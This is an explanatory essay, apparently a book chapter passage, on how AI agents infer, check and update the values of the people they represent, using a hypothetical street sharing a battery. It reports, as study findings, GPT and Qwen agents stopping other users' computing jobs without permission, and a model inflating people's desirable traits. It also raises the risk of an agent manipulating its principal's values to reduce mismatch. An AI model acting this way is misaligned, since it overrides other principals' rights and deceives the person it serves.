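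*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) simulates much the same situation. Each agent can store electricity privately, reduce its demand, add to a shared reserve or draw from it, and is told only to keep its own supply running. The paper finds that the agents overdraw the reserve, causing avoidable harm, although each withdrawal is harmless by itself. All four agents in a run are copies of the same model, so the problem does not require principals with conflicting values.

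Copies can also fail because they make similar decisions. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and agents chose routes after receiving the same information. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. People responded to warnings in different ways, which plausibly helped spread them across the roads. If every agent in Anke's town runs on the same model and receives the same forecast of high prices, they may all charge their batteries in the same hour.

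One remedy is for agents to consider other principals' values. Murukannaiah and colleagues suggest an agent that accumulates something like guilt when it acts against another principal's priorities, and avoids actions that would add to it. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) tested agents that gave priority to whoever was worst off. In a simulated allotment, inequality in well-being was 0.10 with this rule and 0.20 without it, and the worst-off members did better under the rule.

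Agents can also explain their decisions. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulated 200 agents in a pandemic. Half valued only health and the other half valued only freedom. They moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and decided at each meeting whether to wear a mask. An agent gave its reasons as a learned rule, for example that there was no risk of infection and it was meeting a colleague. The other agent accepted the explanation if it would have done the same given the same information. The researchers compared three kinds of society.

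| What agents revealed | Explanations accepted | Average payoff (−3 to 3) | Private information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 58% | 0.59 | 0% |
| The rule behind the decision | 58% | 0.62 | Almost 0% |
| The rule, without private details unrelated to either agent's values | 60% | 0.70 | 25% |

Tzeng and colleagues report large effects, but mostly because the results varied so little between runs, and the gain in acceptance was small, at two percentage points. The privacy result is more useful, since agents that withheld a quarter of their private information lost nothing by it. That result depends on agents knowing what others value, and the simulation gave them this information. The filter could also hide something important. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that values freedom leaves out the risk of infection when it talks to another that values freedom. A person who cares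 little about health may still want to know that she could catch an infection.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) asked whether people are better off with separate agents. They compared a single coordinator that served everybody with teams in which each agent served one user. They tested five recent models on 77 scenarios, which covered four situations where users share something limited. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when agents in a team could message each other.

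| What users shared | Measure | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the fourth situation, a group order or booking, one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honored it about twice as often as teams did.

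With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and more did nothing as teams grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group can score well even when one of its members is treated badly.

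With group orders, agents often ordered before reading a request they should have honored. In at least 94% of the completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Better knowledge of the user's values would not have helped an agent that hadn't read the message. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honored 73% of the requests, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

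In the clinic, teams that could not send messages often did as well as those that could, or better, because their agents shared the patients' notes. Clear instructions helped far more than messaging. When the researchers told agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from any caller and to finish booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams' score rose to 95.3%. This was higher than the coordinator's score, though the coordinator apparently did not have the same instructions.

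These results support using a single agent for the battery in Anke's street, but that agent would have five principals. It would have to know about Tjitske's oxygen machine and everyone's finances, and nobody would argue specifically for Anke. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues found an arrangement that avoids part of this problem. Each user kept an agent, and an extra lead agent with no jobs of its own directed the others. When the researchers told the lead agent to rank jobs by value, the Claude teams did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen.

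Five households on a street could try the same thing, each with an agent informed of its priorities, and with a lead agent deciding when to charge and sell. But the researchers had already assigned a value to every job, and the users' messages made the priorities fairly clear. The households would first have to agree on how much weight to give Tjitske's safety overnight against everyone else's income, and on who may overrule the lead agent when it gets that balance wrong.

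## Checking, contesting and updating the result

Before Anke's agent votes or shares a battery on her behalf, somebody should check the values it has inferred for her. Suppose it has ranked self-determination first, then landscape, then cost. Liscio and colleagues separate two kinds of check. Verification means checking whether the method worked as intended, for example whether the software labelled her reasons correctly. Validation means checking whether the people concerned are satisfied with the result. A method can pass one check and fail the other. The software may count everything correctly and still produce a ranking in which Anke doesn't recognise herself, or a bug may produce a ranking she is satisfied with.

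### Looking for faults in the method

A developer can test a method by inventing a resident with known weights, generating the resident's choices, and checking whether the method recovers the weights, as the firefighter simulations did. With real people, the developer can look for contradictions in the output. Yun and colleagues had a language model fill in a values questionnaire for each participant. On the three items about wealth, the participants' own answers had a reliability of 0.60, but the model's had a reliability of −0.12, which means its answers to the three items did not tend to agree with each other. A wealth score based on the model's answers therefore means little, even if the participant likes it.

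Another check compares the output with theory. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used chat logs to estimate a separate set of values for each of a person's relationships. A language model rated the conversations of 18 people on Schwartz's ten values, which his theory arranges in a circle. Ratings of neighbouring values had an average correlation of 0.26 and ratings of opposite values −0.17, which fits the theory. This is a modest test, because the researchers had told the model to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, so it may have reproduced the circle from its training data.

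### Predicting choices and repeating the estimate

Predicting behaviour that wasn't used to make the estimates tests all the method's steps at once. Koo and colleagues set aside 30% of the conversations and used only the estimated values to guess whom the person had been talking to. The guesses were right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. The estimates therefore contain some information, but it may not be about values. One participant scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, where achievement was the topic of conversation.

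The total score can also mislead. Suppose the agent sets aside 20 of Anke's choices and its ranking predicts 18 of them correctly, while a rival ranking with landscape first predicts 17. If the two rankings make the same prediction for 17 of the choices, only the other three can show which ranking is better, and the agent's ranking gets two of those right while the rival gets one. The agent needs more choices on which the rankings disagree. If her past contains too few, it can ask her to compare imaginary plans.

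Repeating the estimate shows how much of it is noise. The agent should first run the method again on the same records, with a reworded prompt or a different model, and only then on next year's records. Otherwise it can't tell whether a different result comes from an unreliable method or from a change in Anke's values. A stable result may still be wrong, since a classifier that labels her demand for equality as kindness will probably do so every year.

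A different result is also hard to interpret, because the circumstances may have changed rather than the values. One participant in Koo and colleagues' study scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. An agent that saw one project in spring and the other in autumn would have reported a change of values. Yun and colleagues similarly warn that a profile made during exam stress can present a temporary state as a permanent trait. Repeated estimates should therefore cover the same kind of decision in similar circumstances.

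A questionnaire provides a separate estimate of a person's values, but if it differs from the model's estimate, the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. One woman in Yun and colleagues' study gave herself 5 out of 6 for caring about nature, while the model gave her 2. She thought the lower score had some merit, because she did little for nature. An agent voting on a nature reserve for her should probably use her own score, while one predicting whether she will turn up to plant trees should use the model's.

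### Showing people their values

Only Anke can say whether she recognises herself in the ranking, but people recognise themselves too easily. They accept vague, general descriptions of personality as uniquely true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that positive wording made fictitious AI predictions seem more valid, personal, reliable and useful. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), 12 people wrote about their feelings while a meter appeared to measure the emotion in their words. The meter moved at random, yet their median rating of it was "slightly accurate". Some ignored the meter when it fell as they wrote something happy.

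This matters even more because models' errors can be flattering, and people are unlikely to object to flattering errors. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026), a model inferred the communication styles of 20 people from their messages and meetings at work, and it consistently rated them too highly on socially desirable traits.

A decoy makes the test harder to pass. Yun and colleagues' participants rated answers written in their name without knowing which were decoys. Answers based on the opposite of a participant's views scored only 35 out of 100, but some people gave middling scores to answers based on random values because the answers were pleasant and general. If Anke had seen only a random ranking, she might have called it fairly accurate, so her agent should show her its estimate alongside one or two false ones, without labelling them.

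The agent can also ask her opinion before it shows her anything. Participants in Koo and colleagues' study first judged statements such as "I show more achievement towards this contact than that one". When neutral answers were left out, their judgments matched the direction of the software's estimates 71.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But the researchers asked only about the largest differences the software had found for each person. They point out that for very small differences, nobody can tell whether the software is picking up noise or the person lacks self-knowledge.

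Linking each estimate to its evidence lets people dispute the estimate. One participant rejected a low score for universalism because it rested on a joke to his mother. Another participant's apparent religious threats were part of a running joke about *The Exorcist*. A third got the opposite of the results he had expected, but couldn't dispute them after reading the conversations.

Even an accurate profile may lead to bad decisions, so Shang and colleagues also asked participants to compare replies to workplace situations without knowing how the model had produced them. Overall, participants preferred replies based on the inferred profile, but this preference varied a great deal between people and situations. Anke should likewise see both her ranking and how the agent would have voted on five past proposals.

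### Why does Amber differ from everyone else?

Suppose society appears to put safety first and Amber appears to put freedom first, mostly because she voted to let visitors back into nursing homes. Her agent asks why, and she replies that her mother has hardly eaten since the visits stopped. If mental health is missing from the list of values, it needs to be added. If it is already there, the software was wrong to record her vote as support for freedom.

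| Explanation | Evidence that supports it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The list lacks a value | Her reason fits no label, and other people's unlabelled comments resemble it | Add the value and estimate everyone's priorities again |
| The software misread her | Her reason matches a listed value that the software did not record | Correct it, and check others who write as she does |
| She means something different by safety | Asked about safety alone, she scores the proposal high and most others score it low | Learn her grounding separately |
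| The aggregation misrepresents society | She accepts her own ranking, and many others turn out to share it | Try another exponent, or several groups |
| She really does differ | None of the checks finds a fault | Keep her ranking and record the disagreement |

The third row is an addition to the original framework. Liscio and colleagues accept the last possibility and say that Amber will at least have reflected on her values in the process. They also want the people affected to take part in any adjustment, such as retraining the software for a minority language.

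It makes sense to check Amber's labels first because this takes only a short conversation. Adding a value to the list changes everyone's estimates, and the aggregation isn't worth adjusting while its input rankings are wrong.

The procedure starts only when someone differs from the group, so it would miss an equally wrong estimate that happens to match the average. If agents correct only the errors that make people look unusual, the remaining errors will make society look more united than it is. Agents should also question a random sample of people who seem typical.

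### Questions that change the answer

Liscio and colleagues call this kind of conversation guided self-reflection. The agent asks about something the person actually did, such as why she voted for a proposal. Deliberation adds other people, so Amber might understand her own priorities better after arguing with a nurse who ranks safety first. Online discussions without a moderator often become polarised or exclude people. Human moderators improve them but can't cover thousands of participants, so Liscio and colleagues suggest software that prompts people to respond to each other. Their paper proposes this whole process but doesn't test it.

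An obvious danger is that the agent will persuade people to accept its own estimate of their values. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, using a person's own circumstances raised the advice's perceived influence from 4.46 to 5.20, but had no clear effect on the other seven perceptions measured. This result concerns how influential the advice felt, not whether it changed anyone's values.

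In Shang and colleagues' study, people revised their ratings of themselves after reading the evidence for the model's ratings. They may have remembered something they had overlooked, or they may have given in to a confident explanation. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no comparison group that reviewed its ratings without seeing the model's. A better experiment would also show some people a deliberately wrong estimate and count how many adopt it. If they moved towards the wrong estimate as readily as others moved towards the model's actual estimate, people's agreement with the model would not be evidence that it was right.

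Until someone runs such an experiment, the agent should keep Anke's first answer alongside any later one. Yun and colleagues recommend explanations that slow the reader down by showing how uncertain the estimate is, the text behind it and the case for a different reading. The agent could also ask Anke both what would make her support the solar field and what would make her oppose it.

### When values, norms and behaviour come apart

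A correct estimate eventually goes out of date, so McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents. Ajmeri and colleagues say the process should aim for value-norm equilibrium, in which a sociotechnical system's norms agree with its members' values, so that people can follow the rules and act on their values at the same time. The equilibrium may not last, because people join and leave, technology changes and governments pass new laws. Their paper lists six kinds of mismatch.

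| What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and her own values | She gets vaccinated although her religious principles oppose it |
| A person's action and a norm | She doesn't wear a mask during a pandemic |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is compulsory, and she objects to it |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
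| A norm and society's values | A vaccination rule outlives the pandemic |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

Someone who only counted how many people obey would miss most of these. Ajmeri and colleagues note that existing measures can't distinguish people who have made a norm their own from those who obey because they fear punishment. They suggest also recording how people feel about enforcement and how they justify breaking a rule. One violation may be noise, but a pattern of violations with similar justifications is evidence that the rule conflicts with people's values.

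Ajmeri and colleagues expect mismatch between values and norms to build up until it reaches one of two tipping points. Either a shift in values forces a change of norms, for example when people stop following the rules because they no longer trust an organisation to keep them safe, or a norm becomes so widely accepted that it changes people's values. Suppose the households in Anke's street have a rule that the battery keeps a reserve for Tjitske's oxygen machine. If they override the rule every week, it may soon collapse. If, after two winters, they would keep the reserve even without the rule, the rule has changed what they care about. Ajmeri and colleagues say nobody has yet formalised where these tipping points lie.

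The street can respond to a mismatch by revising the norm or by asking members to reconsider their values. An organisation that always revises its norms will end up following passing demands, but if its members never reconsider their values, its rules will have to become increasingly rigid or complicated. The paper suggests prompting reflection when a person repeatedly has no option that satisfies both her values and the norms. It doesn't specify whether the norm or her values should change. A reasonable test is who would be harmed by dropping the norm. If four households find the reserve a nuisance, they have grounds to discuss its size, but not to abolish it while Tjitske depends on it.

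### Could such a system manipulate its members?

Ajmeri and colleagues say openly that guiding a system towards equilibrium includes influencing its members' values. This should worry Anke, because if she dislikes the solar field, the council may find it easier to change her mind than to change the plan. Ajmeri and colleagues also suggest that agents and organisations include measures of mismatch in the objectives they optimise. An agent rewarded for reducing mismatch could succeed by persuading Anke that she never cared much about the horizon.

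The paper doesn't answer this objection directly, but it offers several safeguards. Reflection happens within each principal-agent pair and may only make explicit a priority the person already had. The agent should consult its principal when necessary, and others should be able to audit the reflection. Procedures for revising norms should be fair, transparent and hard to manipulate. The paper also suggests that a system can work well near equilibrium without reaching it, and that disobedience is sometimes desirable.

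These are sensible aims, but the paper has no mechanism to enforce them. An audit would show that Anke's ranking changed after a conversation, but not whether the conversation was fair. It would help to stop rewarding agents when their principals come to agree with the council. Anke's agent should also change her recorded values only with her approval, and let her restore the old ones.

### Noticing problems while the agent is working

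Waiting for an annual review could leave an agent acting on the wrong values for months. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes that self-driving vehicles record what they do and that people report behaviour they dislike. Developers would then use the records to find out which value was at stake.

In one example, a cyclist feels intimidated when a vehicle passes close by, although it has broken no law. If the vehicle recorded only distance and speed, the cause might remain unclear. If it also recorded the light, the road surface and splashing water, the developers might discover that being soaked was part of the problem. They could then improve the vehicle's ability to detect discomfort, forbid close overtaking, or give travel time less priority.

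Rakow and colleagues would also define in advance when a vehicle may make trade-offs by itself. On a motorway in normal traffic, it could balance emissions, travel time and traffic flow. If it became 85% confident that the journey would take more than 20% longer than planned, it would ask the driver. If it became 70% confident that it had to leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it would hand over control. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often such a vehicle would interrupt the driver needlessly or fail to ask when it should.

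Reports also come only from people who choose to complain. A cyclist who now avoids the road won't appear in the records, so somebody has to look for people like her.

Some requirements should stay fixed even when people complain about them. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping law and safety fixed while letting a system revise its other ethical preferences as it runs. For example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey aviation rules, but how far it may disturb wildlife can depend on the season and local opinion. Designers would specify how the drone collects and updates such preferences instead of settling them beforehand. In Anke's street, Tjitske's reserve would be fixed, while the balance between income and self-sufficiency could change every month.

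### Consent, privacy and dissent

Checking values requires more data about people, and the resulting profile is itself sensitive. After seeing their profiles, 70% of Yun and colleagues' participants said they had not felt uneasy about having their chats analysed, but 85% were concerned about companies making such profiles. The chats also revealed things about people who had not agreed to take part, such as one participant's mother and another's roommate.

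Koo and colleagues replaced names with labels before analysis, ran the model on servers managed by their university and deleted the messages afterwards. The model still had to read what the other people in each chat wrote. Some participants in the pilot sessions held back conversations they considered too sensitive, even though they knew the researchers would delete the text. Poor privacy can therefore also make estimates less accurate, because people withhold the conversations that may show the most about their values.

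Liscio and colleagues hold that value inference is legitimate only if people consent to it and have a way to dispute the outcome. Anke should therefore be able to see her ranking and the evidence for it, correct or delete it, and go back to making her own decisions without penalty. Her objection should settle what her own agent does, even if she is wrong about herself, because she answers for its actions. In a public consultation, one person's objection can't settle the group's ranking, but the council should record it and say whether it changed anything.

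The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to much of this. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including personal preferences, interests and behaviour, which closely describes value estimation. Organisations may process data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these stricter rules can also cover sensitive facts that could be inferred from ordinary data. An estimate of how much Anke values tradition might well fall under them.

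The regulation gives people rights to see their data, correct errors and withdraw consent, and restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It is less clear how Anke would prove that a weight of 0.3 for landscape is an error. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, so she may profile herself as she likes, but a company that runs her agent can't rely on that exemption.

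### When is an inference good enough?

Liscio and colleagues treat when to stop checking as an open research problem. They compare it to saturation in interview research, where researchers stop when further interviews add little. The decision would depend on whether people accept each step, how much time and effort they have spent, and whether the results are still changing. But results can stop changing and still be wrong, especially if every round uses the same list and the same software.

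Some decisions need a stricter standard than others. Anke can correct a badly set thermostat within the hour, so a rough estimate is enough. A vote on a solar field that will stand for decades needs far better evidence. Before an agent acts, its principal or the organisation in charge could ask these questions.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Has the person agreed to the inference, and can she correct or withdraw it? | Don't use it |
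| Do all the plausible value systems lead to the same decision? | Continue with the questions below |
| Does the estimate predict choices on which rival estimates disagree? | Collect choices or comparisons that separate them |
| Does it stay much the same with other wording or another model? | Treat the ranking as unknown where it varies |
| Did she give her own view first, and prefer the estimate to a decoy? | Don't count her agreement as evidence |
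| Has she seen the decisions it would lead to? | Show her some examples |
| For a group, has someone checked typical members and looked for people who are missing? | Don't present the result as the group's view |
| Can she reverse the decision cheaply? | Let her make it herself |
| Is there a date for the next check, and a way to report problems before then? | Set both before the agent starts |
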